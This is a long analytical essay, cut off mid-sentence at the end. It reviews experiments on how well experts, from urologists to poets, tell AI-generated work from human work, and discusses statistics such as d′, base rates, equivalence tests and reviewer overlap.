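An experiment at Ruhr University Bochum suggests that medical professionals are no better than humanities scholars at telling ChatGPT's medical essays from students' essays. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* describes how 22 medical professionals, mostly paediatricians and neurologists, and 13 humanities scholars, mostly literary specialists, each received two pairs of German essays. One essay in each pair was by a medical student, and the other was a version by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with the same title and outline. The judges had a week to decide which was ChatGPT's.

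The medical professionals were right in 31 of 43 decisions (72%) and the humanities scholars in 17 of 26 (65%). Because the choices were paired, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.8 and 0.6. Each medical judge had one pair close to their own specialty and one further from it. They were right in 18 of 24 decisions on the more familiar topics and 13 of 19 on the others. Both differences slightly favour subject knowledge, but neither is significant. The study could have missed a moderate advantage, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio between the two groups runs from 0.5 to 3.9.

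The judges' reasons are more informative than the rates. Of the 187 reasons they gave, only three concerned errors of content, all from medical judges. Most were about repetition, redundancy, wording, layout and whether the text had a common thread. The physicians could have checked the medicine, but evidently they seldom did, or seldom found anything wrong. They judged the texts on the same sort of grounds as the literary scholars, with about the same success.

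Experience with ChatGPT made little difference here either. Judges with at least a little experience were right in 20 of 27 decisions (74%), and those with none in 28 of 42 (67%). But the test took place in the summer of 2023, when 60% of the judges had never used ChatGPT and half of the rest had used it only a little, so probably nobody on the panel had experience comparable to that of Russell's editors. In a study by Waltzer and colleagues, which the Bochum researchers cite, 140 college instructors picked out ChatGPT's essay from a pair 70% of the time. Neither experience with ChatGPT nor familiarity with the topic significantly improved their accuracy.

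University teachers judging single texts did no better. Ramos lists a study in which 63 lecturers judging German academic prose recognised 57% of AI excerpts and 64% of human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5.

*Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Shanghai in which 243 medical professionals and 276 relatives of children with asthma assessed advice on the disease. Each person read five questions with answers of a single kind: published answers by experts, answers by GPT-4o, or GPT-4o answers that the model had simplified. After reading all five, they said who had written the answers. The professionals were right 32.5% of the time, barely more often than the relatives, at 31.9%.

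The two groups' accuracy rates match because hardly anyone in either group suspected AI. Among readers of the published answers, 80.6% correctly attributed them to experts, while only 7.3% of those who read the GPT-4o answers recognised the source. Two thirds of the participants had GPT-4o material, so a group that always answered "experts" would be right about a third of the time. The professionals' accuracy was exactly the share of them who had the published answers, 79 of 243, or 32.5%. The experiment is good evidence that doctors and parents assume a human author when they read health advice, but it is almost no evidence about whether doctors are better than parents at telling AI answers from expert ones, since neither group answered "AI" often enough to show any skill.

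In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people who said they knew fake news well were better at judging who wrote news items (a correlation of 0.35). But the paper reports only 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people who each made at least five, which would total more than 5,000. The result deserves little weight until somebody explains the discrepancy.

### Knowing one author well

Subject knowledge helps more when the question is whether a particular person wrote something. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions and kept the model's first four answers to each. For each question, judges saw all five answers and tried to pick Dennett's.

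Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is much better than 51% on single items. Under the same assumptions as for the paired choice, it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, or 77% correct in a choice between two. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted that the experts would be right 80% of the time. Ordinary participants scored near 20%.

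Readers of philosophy blogs, however, scored 48%, almost as high as the experts. Some of them presumably knew Dennett's work, but few can have known it as well as the experts did. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from a general sense of how a philosopher answers a question, and only a little from close knowledge of Dennett's work.

Close knowledge of Dennett's work could also mislead. One question asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts picked an answer by the model, which said that some existing robots already had them, and five picked Dennett's own, which denied it. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), a blog post about the experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel explains that Dennett had argued for most of his career that even a chess machine has beliefs in the relevant sense, but had grown more sceptical late in life. The model had learned from Dennett's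 books, so knowing those books made its answer look more like his.

Style may be a more reliable guide than doctrine when a judge knows an author personally. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) describes a small writing course in which all seven respondents correctly distinguished their instructor's feedback from that of two language models. In two other computing courses, students recognised the larger model's feedback as AI only 51% and 35% of the time. The researchers suggest that the small class knew its instructor's style. Exposure also matters for AI judges. Desai and colleagues found that models best identify the authors whose work plausibly appeared most in their training data.

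### Whether judges can learn

If specialists lack exposure to AI text, training should be able to provide it. The best test of this so far is the Czech experiment, in which readers with feedback averaged 65% correct over the whole session and the others averaged 55%. Milička and colleagues also found that the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair for readers with feedback, while the others did not improve. If the rise was steady, readers with feedback went from about 53% correct on the first pair to about 75% on the twentieth.

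Feedback seems to have worked mainly by removing false beliefs about AI writing. Readers who got no feedback expected the AI passage to be more static, formal and cohesive than the human one, so they tended to be right when it was and wrong when it wasn't. Among readers who got feedback, these differences in style mostly stopped affecting whether they were right.

Milička and colleagues also asked how often people used language models, and found no link with accuracy in either group. This is the strongest evidence against reading Russell's result to mean that frequent use alone makes people better at detecting AI text. The two results are compatible if the skill comes from editing AI prose critically. The Czech question covered any kind of use, and Russell's daily user in finance also did badly. The Czech passages were also only about 100 words long, while Russell's articles averaged 600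 to 800, which gives readers many more chances to notice habits in the writing.

Other attempts at training have achieved less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged about 37 texts each, across ten genres, and were right around 59% of the time. They improved with practice by 0.1 to 0.2%, which the researchers call practically negligible. Two automatic detectors scored 88% on the same texts.

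*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* tested 19 researchers and practitioners who work with language models. They judged texts in their native languages, nine in total, and averaged 87.6% accuracy. The study excluded laypeople because it aimed to measure the best people can do. Most of the tests asked judges to choose between two texts, and 87.6% on such pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Most of the individual results come from one judge.

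Across these tests, judges averaged 95% when they saw labelled examples first and 83% when they did not. This gap overstates how much the examples helped. Most of it comes from two sets, Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, on which judges without examples scored about 50%. Chinese question-and-answer texts were tested both ways, and judges scored 100% with examples and 99.6% without.

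Frequent users of language models knew AI text as well as anybody, but they still couldn't distinguish it from human writing in tweets or encyclopaedia articles. Tweets are short, and language models have been trained on enormous quantities of encyclopaedia text. Familiarity with AI text helps a judge only when a text is long enough, and its form free enough, for differences to appear.

### Reading a rate from a panel of specialists

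If specialists who have seldom read AI text identify it at a near-chance rate, colleagues like them would probably not notice such text in their ordinary work, which matters to a journal editor or an examiner. The result is weak evidence that the text has no detectable signs of AI authorship, because one group of readers had a d′ of 0.1 on Russell's first batch of articles and another had a d′ of more than 2.5. It is also weak evidence that the content is as good as an expert's, because both physicians and editors judged mostly by style.

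A rate well above chance from such a panel is easier to interpret. If people with little practice can see a difference, practised readers probably can too, so the score is better read as a minimum. The difference may still be unimportant, such as frequent use of the name Emily.

Researchers could make these detection rates much more informative with little extra effort. They could ask judges how often they write with language models or edit their output, rather than whether they have ever used one. They could also show the panel a few dozen labelled examples and test it again on new items. A large improvement would mean that the first score mostly reflected the judges' inexperience.

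For panels that have already reported, it is often impossible to tell which explanation applies. The urologists may have scored a d′ of 0.3 because they did not know what to look for, or because a 250-word abstract with four fixed headings contains as few clues as a tweet. Giving the same 60 abstracts to a few people who edit AI text every day would help decide between these explanations.

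## How task design, base rates and sample size move the results

The main panels' hit rates range from 19% to 100%, and their false-alarm rates from 0% to 71%. The panels worked under very different conditions.

| Judges | Items | AI share | Task | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 psychiatrists (PARRY) | 8 pairs of interviews | 50% | Pick the program from a pair | 51% | 49% |
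| 5 physicians (Dr. CaBot) | 27 pairs of case discussions | 50% | Pick the AI from a pair | 26% | 71% |
| 8 urologists | 60 abstracts | 75% | Label each one, "unsure" allowed | 49% | 38% |
| 4 physicists | 32 proposals | 75% | Label each one | 79% | 28% |
| 2 poets | 1 pair of poems | 50% | Pick the AI from a pair | 100% | 0% |
| 50 humanities students and graduates | 38 poems | 50% | Label each one | 48% | 46% |
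| 16 people who know poetry and AI writing | 180 poems | 75% | Rate each one on five criteria | 45% | 58% |
| 44 software developers | 40 functions | 50% | Label each one | 41% | 42% |
| 16 API design experts | 3 specifications | 33% | Pick the AI from three | 19% | 41% |
| 5 frequent users of language models | 300 articles | 50% | Label each one | 87% | 6% |

In a paired choice, a judge who picks the wrong item has called a human's work AI, so the share of AI work identified correctly and the share of human work called AI add up to 100%. The physicians' rates add up to slightly less because one physician answered "unsure" about one pair. The API experts mistook 13 of the 32 human specifications they saw for AI work, which gives the 41%.

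The last two columns can't be used to rank the professions or the AI systems, because the conditions in the other columns also affect the rates.

### Whether the judges expect an AI

Researchers usually tell the judges that some of the items come from an AI. Ramos includes a 2026 study by Kober and colleagues that compared people with and without this warning. Women talked with virtual characters controlled by either an AI or a human experimenter. Those who were warned that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not.

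Ramos lists only 21 participants. Even if each condition had 21, the 95% intervals would be about 65% to 95% with the warning and 32% to 71% without it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction makes sense, though, because someone who suspects a machine can ask questions that might expose it, while someone who learns of the possibility afterwards has to rely on memories of an ordinary conversation.

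A direct question can have a similar effect. In *Avatars versus the people*, 50 participants looked at faces, some of which were computer-made avatars. In reply to two open questions, 14 (28%) mentioned avatars or something similar, but 42 (84%) said they had noticed avatars when the researchers asked directly. Some may have noticed them but not thought it worth mentioning, and others may have said yes because the question suggested it.

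Experts in a blind test know to look for AI work, so they probably detect more of it than they would while reviewing papers on an ordinary day, when nothing prompts them to look. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which recipients who knew nothing about a message's origin assumed that a person had written it.

### Which answers the judges can give

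The score expected from guessing depends on the number of options, which published percentages do not always make clear. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists read summaries of medical research by an expert and by three AI models, and picked the one they thought the expert had written. They were right 32 times out of 50 (64%), and the paper concludes that telling the expert's summaries from the AI ones was sometimes challenging.

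If each of the 50 judgments was a label on a single summary, guessing would score about 50%, and luck would produce a score at least as far from 50% as the specialists' 64% about one time in 15. But if the specialists picked the expert's summary from a set of four, guessing would score 25%, and 64% would correspond to a d′ of about 1.3, nearly as high as the physicists'. The second reading seems more likely, because 50 is not a multiple of four, so it is unlikely that the specialists labelled every summary in every set.

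An "unsure" option has little effect on the results when judges seldom use it. When Hack and colleagues counted the urologists' 14 "unsure" answers as mistakes, the hit rate for Claude's abstracts fell only from 40.0% to 38.3%. The option has a much larger effect when judges choose it for most items, as the graders of the emergency diagnoses did.

### The length and preparation of the texts

Urologists could barely recognise AI abstracts, but urologists who marked whole examination papers did very well. According to *Can ChatGPT pass the urology fellowship examination?*, they recognised every paper by ChatGPT and mistook two papers by trainees for ChatGPT's, an accuracy of 91.7%, which implies 24 papers in total. They may have done better partly because whole papers contain far more text, but the models they faced, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also much older than those in the abstract study.

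As a rough estimate from signal detection theory, if each further 250 words gave a judge independent evidence as strong as the first 250, d′ would grow with the square root of the length, and a text sixteen times as long would raise the urologists' d′ from 0.3 to 1.2. The real gain may be smaller, because later paragraphs repeat the habits of earlier ones, or larger, if a judge has to see a habit several times before noticing it.

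How researchers obtain the AI text can matter even more. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) asked 100 clinicians who had worked with patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to read short descriptions of fictional patients and say whether an AI had written each one. The clinicians attributed 78% of the descriptions to AI when the models worked from a plain request. They attributed 15% to AI when a more elaborate method built each description around a psychological account of the patient's problem, and 51% when the same method left out that account.

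For the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method reduced the rate to 0%. These figures are all hit rates, the share of AI descriptions that clinicians identified as AI. Without knowing how often the same clinicians suspected human descriptions, we can't tell whether they had lost the ability to distinguish the two or saw no reason to answer "AI" when a description was good. But the drop from 78% to 15% shows that we can learn little about AI text in general from a hit rate.

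Researchers also have to decide how closely to match the human and AI texts. The urology abstracts had matching headings but not matching lengths, while Liu and colleagues evened out the layout and grammar of the physics proposals. Matching suits a test of whether wording and content reveal the author, but it makes the test less realistic, because journal editors receive manuscripts with typing errors, odd lengths and unusual headings.

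### What an "AI" verdict is worth

The 16 people in the table who know poetry and AI writing took part in the survey in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*. They made 320 judgments, 240 on poems by three open AI models and 80 on human poems. When they judged a poem to be AI-written, they were right 70% of the time (109 of 155).

When raters called a poem AI, they were right 70% of the time. But 75% of the judgments were on AI poems, so someone who picked poems at random and called them all AI would have been right 75% of the time. Learning that a rater had called a poem AI should therefore have made a person slightly less confident that it was. Verdicts of "human" were also less accurate than random picking. They were right 21% of the time, when 25% of the judgments were on human poems.

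The two rates give a d′ of about −0.3, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero if the judgments are independent. The raters may have had a slight tendency to mislabel the poems, or they may have been guessing.

Some of the survey's other results are hard to interpret. Raters judged how likely each poem was to be AI-made on five criteria, such as clarity and originality, but were never asked for an overall verdict, an omission the researchers list as a limitation. The researchers do not explain how they turned the five ratings into "AI" or "human", and a different rule would have given different rates. Pairs of raters classified only 36% of the poems they both read the same way, although two coin tosses would match half the time. This suggests that the classifications had more than two possible values before the researchers simplified them.

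The researchers also report that raters never detected 30 of the AI poems, and call this "absolute camouflage". But no poem had more than two raters. If each set of 20 poems had the same mix of AI and human poems, 105 AI poems had two raters. Raters missed AI poems 55% of the time, so both raters would miss about 31 of those 105 by chance.

The poems in the survey came from a collection of about 6,000. The researchers also had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, classify the collection without any training on it. It recognised 93% of the AI poems and 80% of the human ones, a d′ of about 2.3. Its most common reason for correctly calling a poem human was non-standard grammar and text-speak, such as "u" for "you". So the human and AI poems differed in detectable ways, but the raters evidently made little use of the differences.

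The share of "AI" verdicts that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the share π of items that are AI-made:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

The physicists flagged 79% of the AI proposals and 28% of the human ones as AI. At those rates, an "AI" verdict would be right about 74% of the time if half of all proposals were AI-made. If only one in twenty were AI-made, physicists reading 1,000 proposals would flag about 40 of the 50 AI ones and about 266 of the 950 human ones, so only 13% of their "AI" verdicts would be correct.

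| AI share of the items | Urologists | Physicists | Frequent users of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 57% | 74% | 94% |
| 25% | 30% | 48% | 84% |
| 5% | 6% | 13% | 45% |

Each cell gives the share of "AI" verdicts that would be right. The five frequent users are among the best human judges in these studies, but if only one article in twenty were AI-made, more than half of their "AI" verdicts would be wrong. A good score in a balanced test therefore gives little reason to act on one person's suspicion where AI work is rare.

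The same calculation is quicker with odds, because an "AI" verdict multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by H/F. This ratio is about 2.8 for the physicists, 15 for the frequent users, 1.3 for the urologists and 0.8 for the poetry raters, whose "AI" verdicts therefore lowered the odds.

### Judges' guesses about the mix

The table above assumes that judges keep the same hit and false-alarm rates whatever the mix. They probably would not, because a judge who expects few AI items needs stronger evidence before answering "AI". Signal detection theory gives the threshold that makes a judge right as often as possible. In terms of c, the measure of response bias, it is

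$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where π is now the share of AI items that the judge expects. With the physicists' d′ of about 1.4, a judge who followed this rule would get the following rates.

| Expected AI share | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 46% | 7% |
| 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 75% | 93% | 54% |

The judge is equally skilled in all four rows. A paper that reported only the hit rate could make this judge look almost unable to tell the difference or almost infallible, depending on what the judge expected. People usually move their thresholds less than the optimal amount given by the formula, so the real differences should be smaller but in the same direction.

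Nobody told the physicists how many proposals came from AI. Their answers fit an expected AI share of about 54%, and the urologists' answers fit about half, but the true share was 75% in both cases. Judges might naturally assume an even split when nobody tells them the share, though these figures can't show what the judges actually assumed.

One physicist certainly had some mix of human and AI proposals in mind, having answered "AI" for one proposal because they had "already selected two humans". Such a quota makes each answer depend on earlier ones and limits the score. A judge who insisted on calling exactly half of the 32 proposals human would have to mislabel at least 8 of the 24 AI proposals, so their hit rate could not exceed 67%, even if they could tell the texts apart perfectly.

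Researchers can reduce the problem by telling every judge the true share of AI work. This gives judges information they would lack outside the experiment, but at least they all have the same information. If researchers prefer to keep the share secret, they can ask judges afterwards what they assumed it was.

### Failing to beat chance

A panel that does not score significantly above chance has not shown that the texts are indistinguishable, since a small study can easily miss a real ability to tell them apart. A recent example is *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that turns clinical notes and images into a case report, a published account of one unusual patient. Thirty-two clinicians with at least five years' experience of reviewing case reports each read five pairs of reports. Each pair contained the program's report and the published report on the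 same patient, and the clinicians had to pick the program's.

Chu and colleagues found that 26 of the clinicians (81%) were right in at most three of their five pairs, and concluded that most "did not consistently identify which report was generated".

Three out of five is an easy limit to stay within, even for a clinician with real ability.

| Chance of being right on each pair | Chance of at most three right out of five |
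|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 81% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 47% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 8% |

A clinician who is right 70% of the time would, nearly half the time, be counted among those who "did not consistently identify" the program's reports. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that someone guessing would meet this criterion 81.25% of the time, and they call the measure descriptive.

The count of 26 gives some information about the whole panel. If all the clinicians were right 70% of the time, we would expect only about 15 of them to have met the criterion. If they were all equally accurate, the result is consistent with an accuracy of about 40% to 61%.

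But the clinicians may not have been equally good. Suppose that ten of them were right 70% of the time and the other 22 were right 30% of the time, because they had the wrong idea of what AI prose looks like. On average, 26 of these 32 would also meet the criterion, though all of them would be responding to a real difference. This is because a clinician who got all five pairs wrong counts the same as one who got three right. The number of correct choices out of 160 would have been more useful, but Chu and colleagues do not give it.

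Four AI judges reportedly picked out the program's report 64% of the time on average, so at least some of the reports contained clues to their source.

### Testing for equivalence

Researchers who want to show that judges can't tell two kinds of text apart need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest ability to tell the texts apart that they would consider unimportant. They might decide, for instance, that an accuracy between 40% and 60% in paired choices is close enough to guessing. They then run two tests, one to rule out an accuracy below 40% and one to rule out an accuracy above 60%. In the usual version, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 40% and 60%.

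In an ordinary significance test, the starting assumption is that the judges are guessing, and a small study will often fail to reject it. In an equivalence test, the starting assumption is that the judges can tell AI work from human work well enough to matter, so a small study will often fail to show that their accuracy is close to chance.

The psychiatrists who judged PARRY were right 51% of the time, with a 90% interval of about 38% to 64%, which is too wide to show that their accuracy was within ten points of chance. The interval for the humanities students who judged Hebrew poems was about 46% to 56%, which is narrow enough to show accuracy within ten points of chance but not within five. The urologists' balanced accuracy was 56%, with an interval of about 52% to 60%, so they were probably better than chance, but by ten points or less.

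The margin is a matter of judgment, and researchers should set it before they see the data. Stating it in d′ accounts for the task design, because 60% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36 in a paired choice but about 0.51 on single items.

If the judges are guessing, a study needs about 210 independent paired choices to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a ten-point margin, and about 860 with a five-point margin. Few of the panels in the first table made that many judgments, and none made independent ones.

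### Judgments that share a judge or an item

Hack and colleagues explain that the urologists' judgments were not independent, because those by the same urologist reflect that person's habits and those of the same abstract reflect whatever is odd about it. Their statistical model therefore gives each urologist and each abstract a separate baseline chance of a correct answer.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much such sharing costs. If n judgments come in groups of m, and the judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

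$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent judgments. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, a revised version of the Dr. CaBot paper, confirm that their 62 trials came from 31 pairs of texts. Five physicians judged these pairs, about six each. With a correlation of 0.3 between one physician's answers, the 31 decisions would be worth about 12 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation, so this is only an illustration.

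The software developers' results have the same problem with shared items. The developers were right in 49.8% of 880 judgments, but those judgments covered only 40 functions, each judged by about 22 developers. If the judgments were independent, the 90% interval would be about 47% to 53%, which passes an equivalence test with a five-point margin. If judgments of the same function have a correlation of 0.2, the 880 carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, the interval widens to about 43% to 56%, and the result fails the test.

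Adding judges can't make up for having too few items. All 16 API experts judged the same AI specification. With a correlation of 0.2 between their answers, the 16 judgments are worth about four independent ones, and even a thousand experts' judgments would be worth no more than five.

One judge can also change a conclusion in a small panel, as the senior urologist did for the GPT and Gemini results. Hack and colleagues therefore treat those two results as exploratory and only the Claude result as stable.

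### The review of thirty studies

Ramos's systematic review, from April 2026, is the broadest summary of this research. It concludes that people, on average, do not distinguish AI content from human content reliably better than chance. Of the 30 studies, 17 reported that they could not show their judges beat chance, six reported that their judges could tell the difference, and the other seven drew no clear conclusion. Some studies had two sets of results, so Ramos compares 34 accuracy figures. Eight were significantly above 50%: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

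Ramos decided against calculating one pooled accuracy because the studies differed so much in their judges, materials and measures. This seems right, since an average over children looking at pictures and surgeons reading manuscripts would describe neither group. But Ramos still draws a general conclusion from counting studies, which raises some of the same difficulties. The 17 studies that could not show an ability include the one on half-marathon training plans, in which six judges had an accuracy of 67%. Ramos also pools some results, giving a weighted average of 58% for application statements, essays and manuscripts.

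A more serious problem is the sample size used to calculate the confidence intervals. Most of the studies published only the overall percentage correct, so Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, however many items each judge had read. This counts a judge who is right about 60 of 80 texts as having made a single judgment.

On this method, a panel that is right 60% of the time needs at least 97 judges to count as better than chance. Most of the expert panels in the review had fewer than 25. The eight results counted as above chance do not include the two poets or the two raters who recognised AI-written physiotherapy statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The four physicists, who were right in 99 of 128 judgments, would not count either, because with a sample size of four their interval would run from about 32% to 96%.

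Ramos had a reason for caution, because one person's judgments are not independent. But counting only the judges assumes that each judge is either always right or always wrong, and the physicists' individual scores ranged only from 59% to 88%.

The same choice also hides good evidence that people are close to chance. In a study of restaurant reviews, 80 people made 800 judgments and got about half of them right. The margin of error is about 11 points if the sample size is 80 people and about 3.5 if it is 800 judgments, and the right figure lies somewhere in between. In studies with hundreds of readers but only a few texts, the intervals may instead be too narrow, because they ignore the role of chance in which texts were chosen.

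Some of the 34 figures are hit rates rather than accuracies, and a hit rate has no fixed chance level to compare it with. The 28% for university instructors is their chance of recognising a machine translation. Ramos counts the 63.7% from a study of photorealistic images among the results above chance, but it also appears to be a hit rate.

The review's main finding probably still holds for ordinary readers of short texts. Five of its text studies had more than 100 judges, and four of those found no clear ability to tell AI text from human text. The finding is much less secure for specialists. Most of their panels were so small that, by this method, only very high scores would have counted as better than chance, and for panels of two even perfect scores would not have.

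Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results from a single database, and acknowledges that some studies may be missing. Adding more studies would not fix the intervals, because that requires each judge's hits and false alarms, which most of the 30 studies did not publish.

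## Whether the rates track competence

A study large enough to pass an equivalence test shows that one panel could hardly tell AI work from human work. Anyone who concludes from this that the AI works at expert level is also assuming four things:

1. The judges would notice any difference that matters.
2. The human work in the comparison is good.
3. The items in the study represent the task.
4. Competence at the task shows in the finished text.

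In several of the studies, how often experts identified the AI work did not reflect its quality. Psychiatrists could not pick out a version of PARRY that printed sentences at random. Physicists recognised most of the AI research proposals but gave them the same marks as the human ones. Physicians usually mistook Dr. CaBot's discussions for the experts', quite possibly because they thought CaBot's were better.

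### What an ideal judge could conclude

The inference does work for an ideal judge, someone who knows every habit of both kinds of author and can also run the code, look up the references and learn the patient's final diagnosis. If AI work failed any check more often than human work, this judge could use that check to tell them apart. So if even the ideal judge does no better than chance, AI work and human work must pass every check equally often. More generally, if A is the best balanced accuracy that any judge could reach, then for any check that a piece of work can pass or fail,

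$$|\,P(\text{AI work passes}) - P(\text{human work passes})\,| \le 2A - 1$$

A judge could decide using only the result of the check. That judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate would differ by exactly the gap in pass rates, so their balanced accuracy would be 50% plus half the gap. This can't exceed A, the balanced accuracy of the best possible judge. If A is 55%, the pass rates differ by at most ten points.

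A real panel's score can be far below A. Judges who never run the code or look up the references can score 50% even when the two kinds of work differ greatly.

A large gap in quality may barely change the rate, so even a good panel could miss an important difference. In the emergency-room study, o1's lists at triage contained the right diagnosis 12 percentage points more often than the better internist's. A judge who knew the diagnoses and called every correct list "AI" and every wrong one "human" would be right only 56% of the time. The urologists had the same balanced accuracy, and most panels are too small to distinguish it from chance.

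### The human work and the choice of items

Matching human work shows competence only if the human work is good. The API experts thought both engineers' specifications met the requirements poorly, so an AI could have matched them with a poor design. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about a third of the human changes.

The choice of items can also make the task easier than the job. Researchers need pieces that judges can read in a reasonable time and that both the AI and the human can produce, which rules out much of the harder work. For example, Dr. CaBot's developers left out cases in which the expert drew figures, and the physicists read one-page plans rather than projects.

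A small sample also hides rare failures. If an AI makes a serious mistake in one piece of work out of fifty, a panel that reads thirty pieces has a 55% chance of seeing none.

### Claims that a reader has to check

Judges can assess a poem from its text alone, but a diagnosis or a peer review makes claims about something outside the text, and a judge who reads only the text can't tell whether they are true. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper on future air pollution in China and objected that climate models are known to underestimate fine particles there, and that the paper had not corrected for this. The underestimate is real and the objection reads like a specialist's, but the paper did correct for it with a calibration equation. The scientist who checked the review identified the correction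 by line number.

Sociologists use the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) draws on research into this ability and reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland. Discrimination studies mostly test interactional expertise. The review of the air pollution paper showed plenty of it, but the reviewer had missed a procedure described in the paper.

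### Scientists rating reviews point by point

Kim and colleagues measured the quality of AI reviews directly. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had released the official peer reviews for each paper, and the pre-review manuscript was available. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, and each could make up to five criticisms per paper. The models could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, but not the publisher's site.

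The researchers split the human reviews into single criticisms too, making 2,960 in all. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating them, each on papers from their own field. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had at least some significance, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper.

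| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points tended to be more important. On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human reviewer, and the other two models did about as well. "Human level" is also a loose standard, since the best and worst human reviewers of the same paper were 13 points apart on correctness, and all three models fell between them.

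The limit of five criticisms probably favored the models, because human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and a reviewer who can list only five can leave out the trivial ones. Kim and colleagues instead consider the limit a stricter test for AI. The models also had instructions to quote evidence for every point, which the human reviewers presumably did not. The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, since a survey asked them which AI reviewers matched the human ones, so their opinions of AI could have raised or lowered the ratings.

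The ratings are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 86% of the time. But they called nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. If both used "incorrect" equally often, the published figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only a little more than a third of the time.

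The scientists' comments are more specific than any overall rate. Of 260 comments on weaknesses, 54 were about a model ignoring what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for instance, asked for a particle physics paper to include details that the collaborations at CERN usually keep internal. In 37 comments, the scientists objected that a model had called something missing that was in the paper. But 28 comments praised the models for reading the submitted code, and one scientist admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long.

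### What judging one item at a time cannot show

An editor who asks three people to review a paper hopes they will notice different things. Kim and colleagues compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms, each from two reviewers of the same paper, and counted a pair as a match if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching, after agreeing with hand-made labels on 93% of 164 test pairs. The criticisms matched in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, about 3% from two human reviewers, and 5% from a human and an AI.

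List length explains part of the sevenfold gap, because the share of matching pairs falls as the lists get longer. Two AI reviews with about four criticisms each form about 18 pairs, of which 21%, or between three and four, match. Two human reviews with about nine criticisms each form nearly 80 pairs, of which 3%, or between two and three, match. Relative to the length of their lists, the AI reviewers still overlapped perhaps three times as much as the human ones.

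Overlap between models' criticisms limits what a panel of models can add. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms in a given human review, about as many as a second human reviewer did (26%). If three models each found 27% independently, together they would find about 61%, but they found 46%. Even an expert judge reading reviews one at a time could not notice this overlap, because each review looks fine alone.

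A judge who rates only the criticisms a review makes cannot see what it leaves out, and so can overrate the reviewer. Kim and colleagues later turned their ratings into an automatic benchmark. On that benchmark, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met all three standards, but GPT-5.4 raised only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 is a poor reviewer, because human reviewers also miss most of each other's points.

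### Better than human

As Feigenbaum remarked, a system can also be easy to pick out because it surpasses people. In a recent example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, when the best earlier bound was 240. A number theorist who knew the earlier record could tell at once which theorem was new, even with the names removed.

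A simple model shows why the rate has no direction. Suppose that AI and human work differ only in quality, that quality varies along the same bell curve in both groups, and that judges see it exactly. Let the average AI work be μ standard deviations better than the average human work. In a paired choice, a judge who knows whether the AI is better or worse picks out its work with probability

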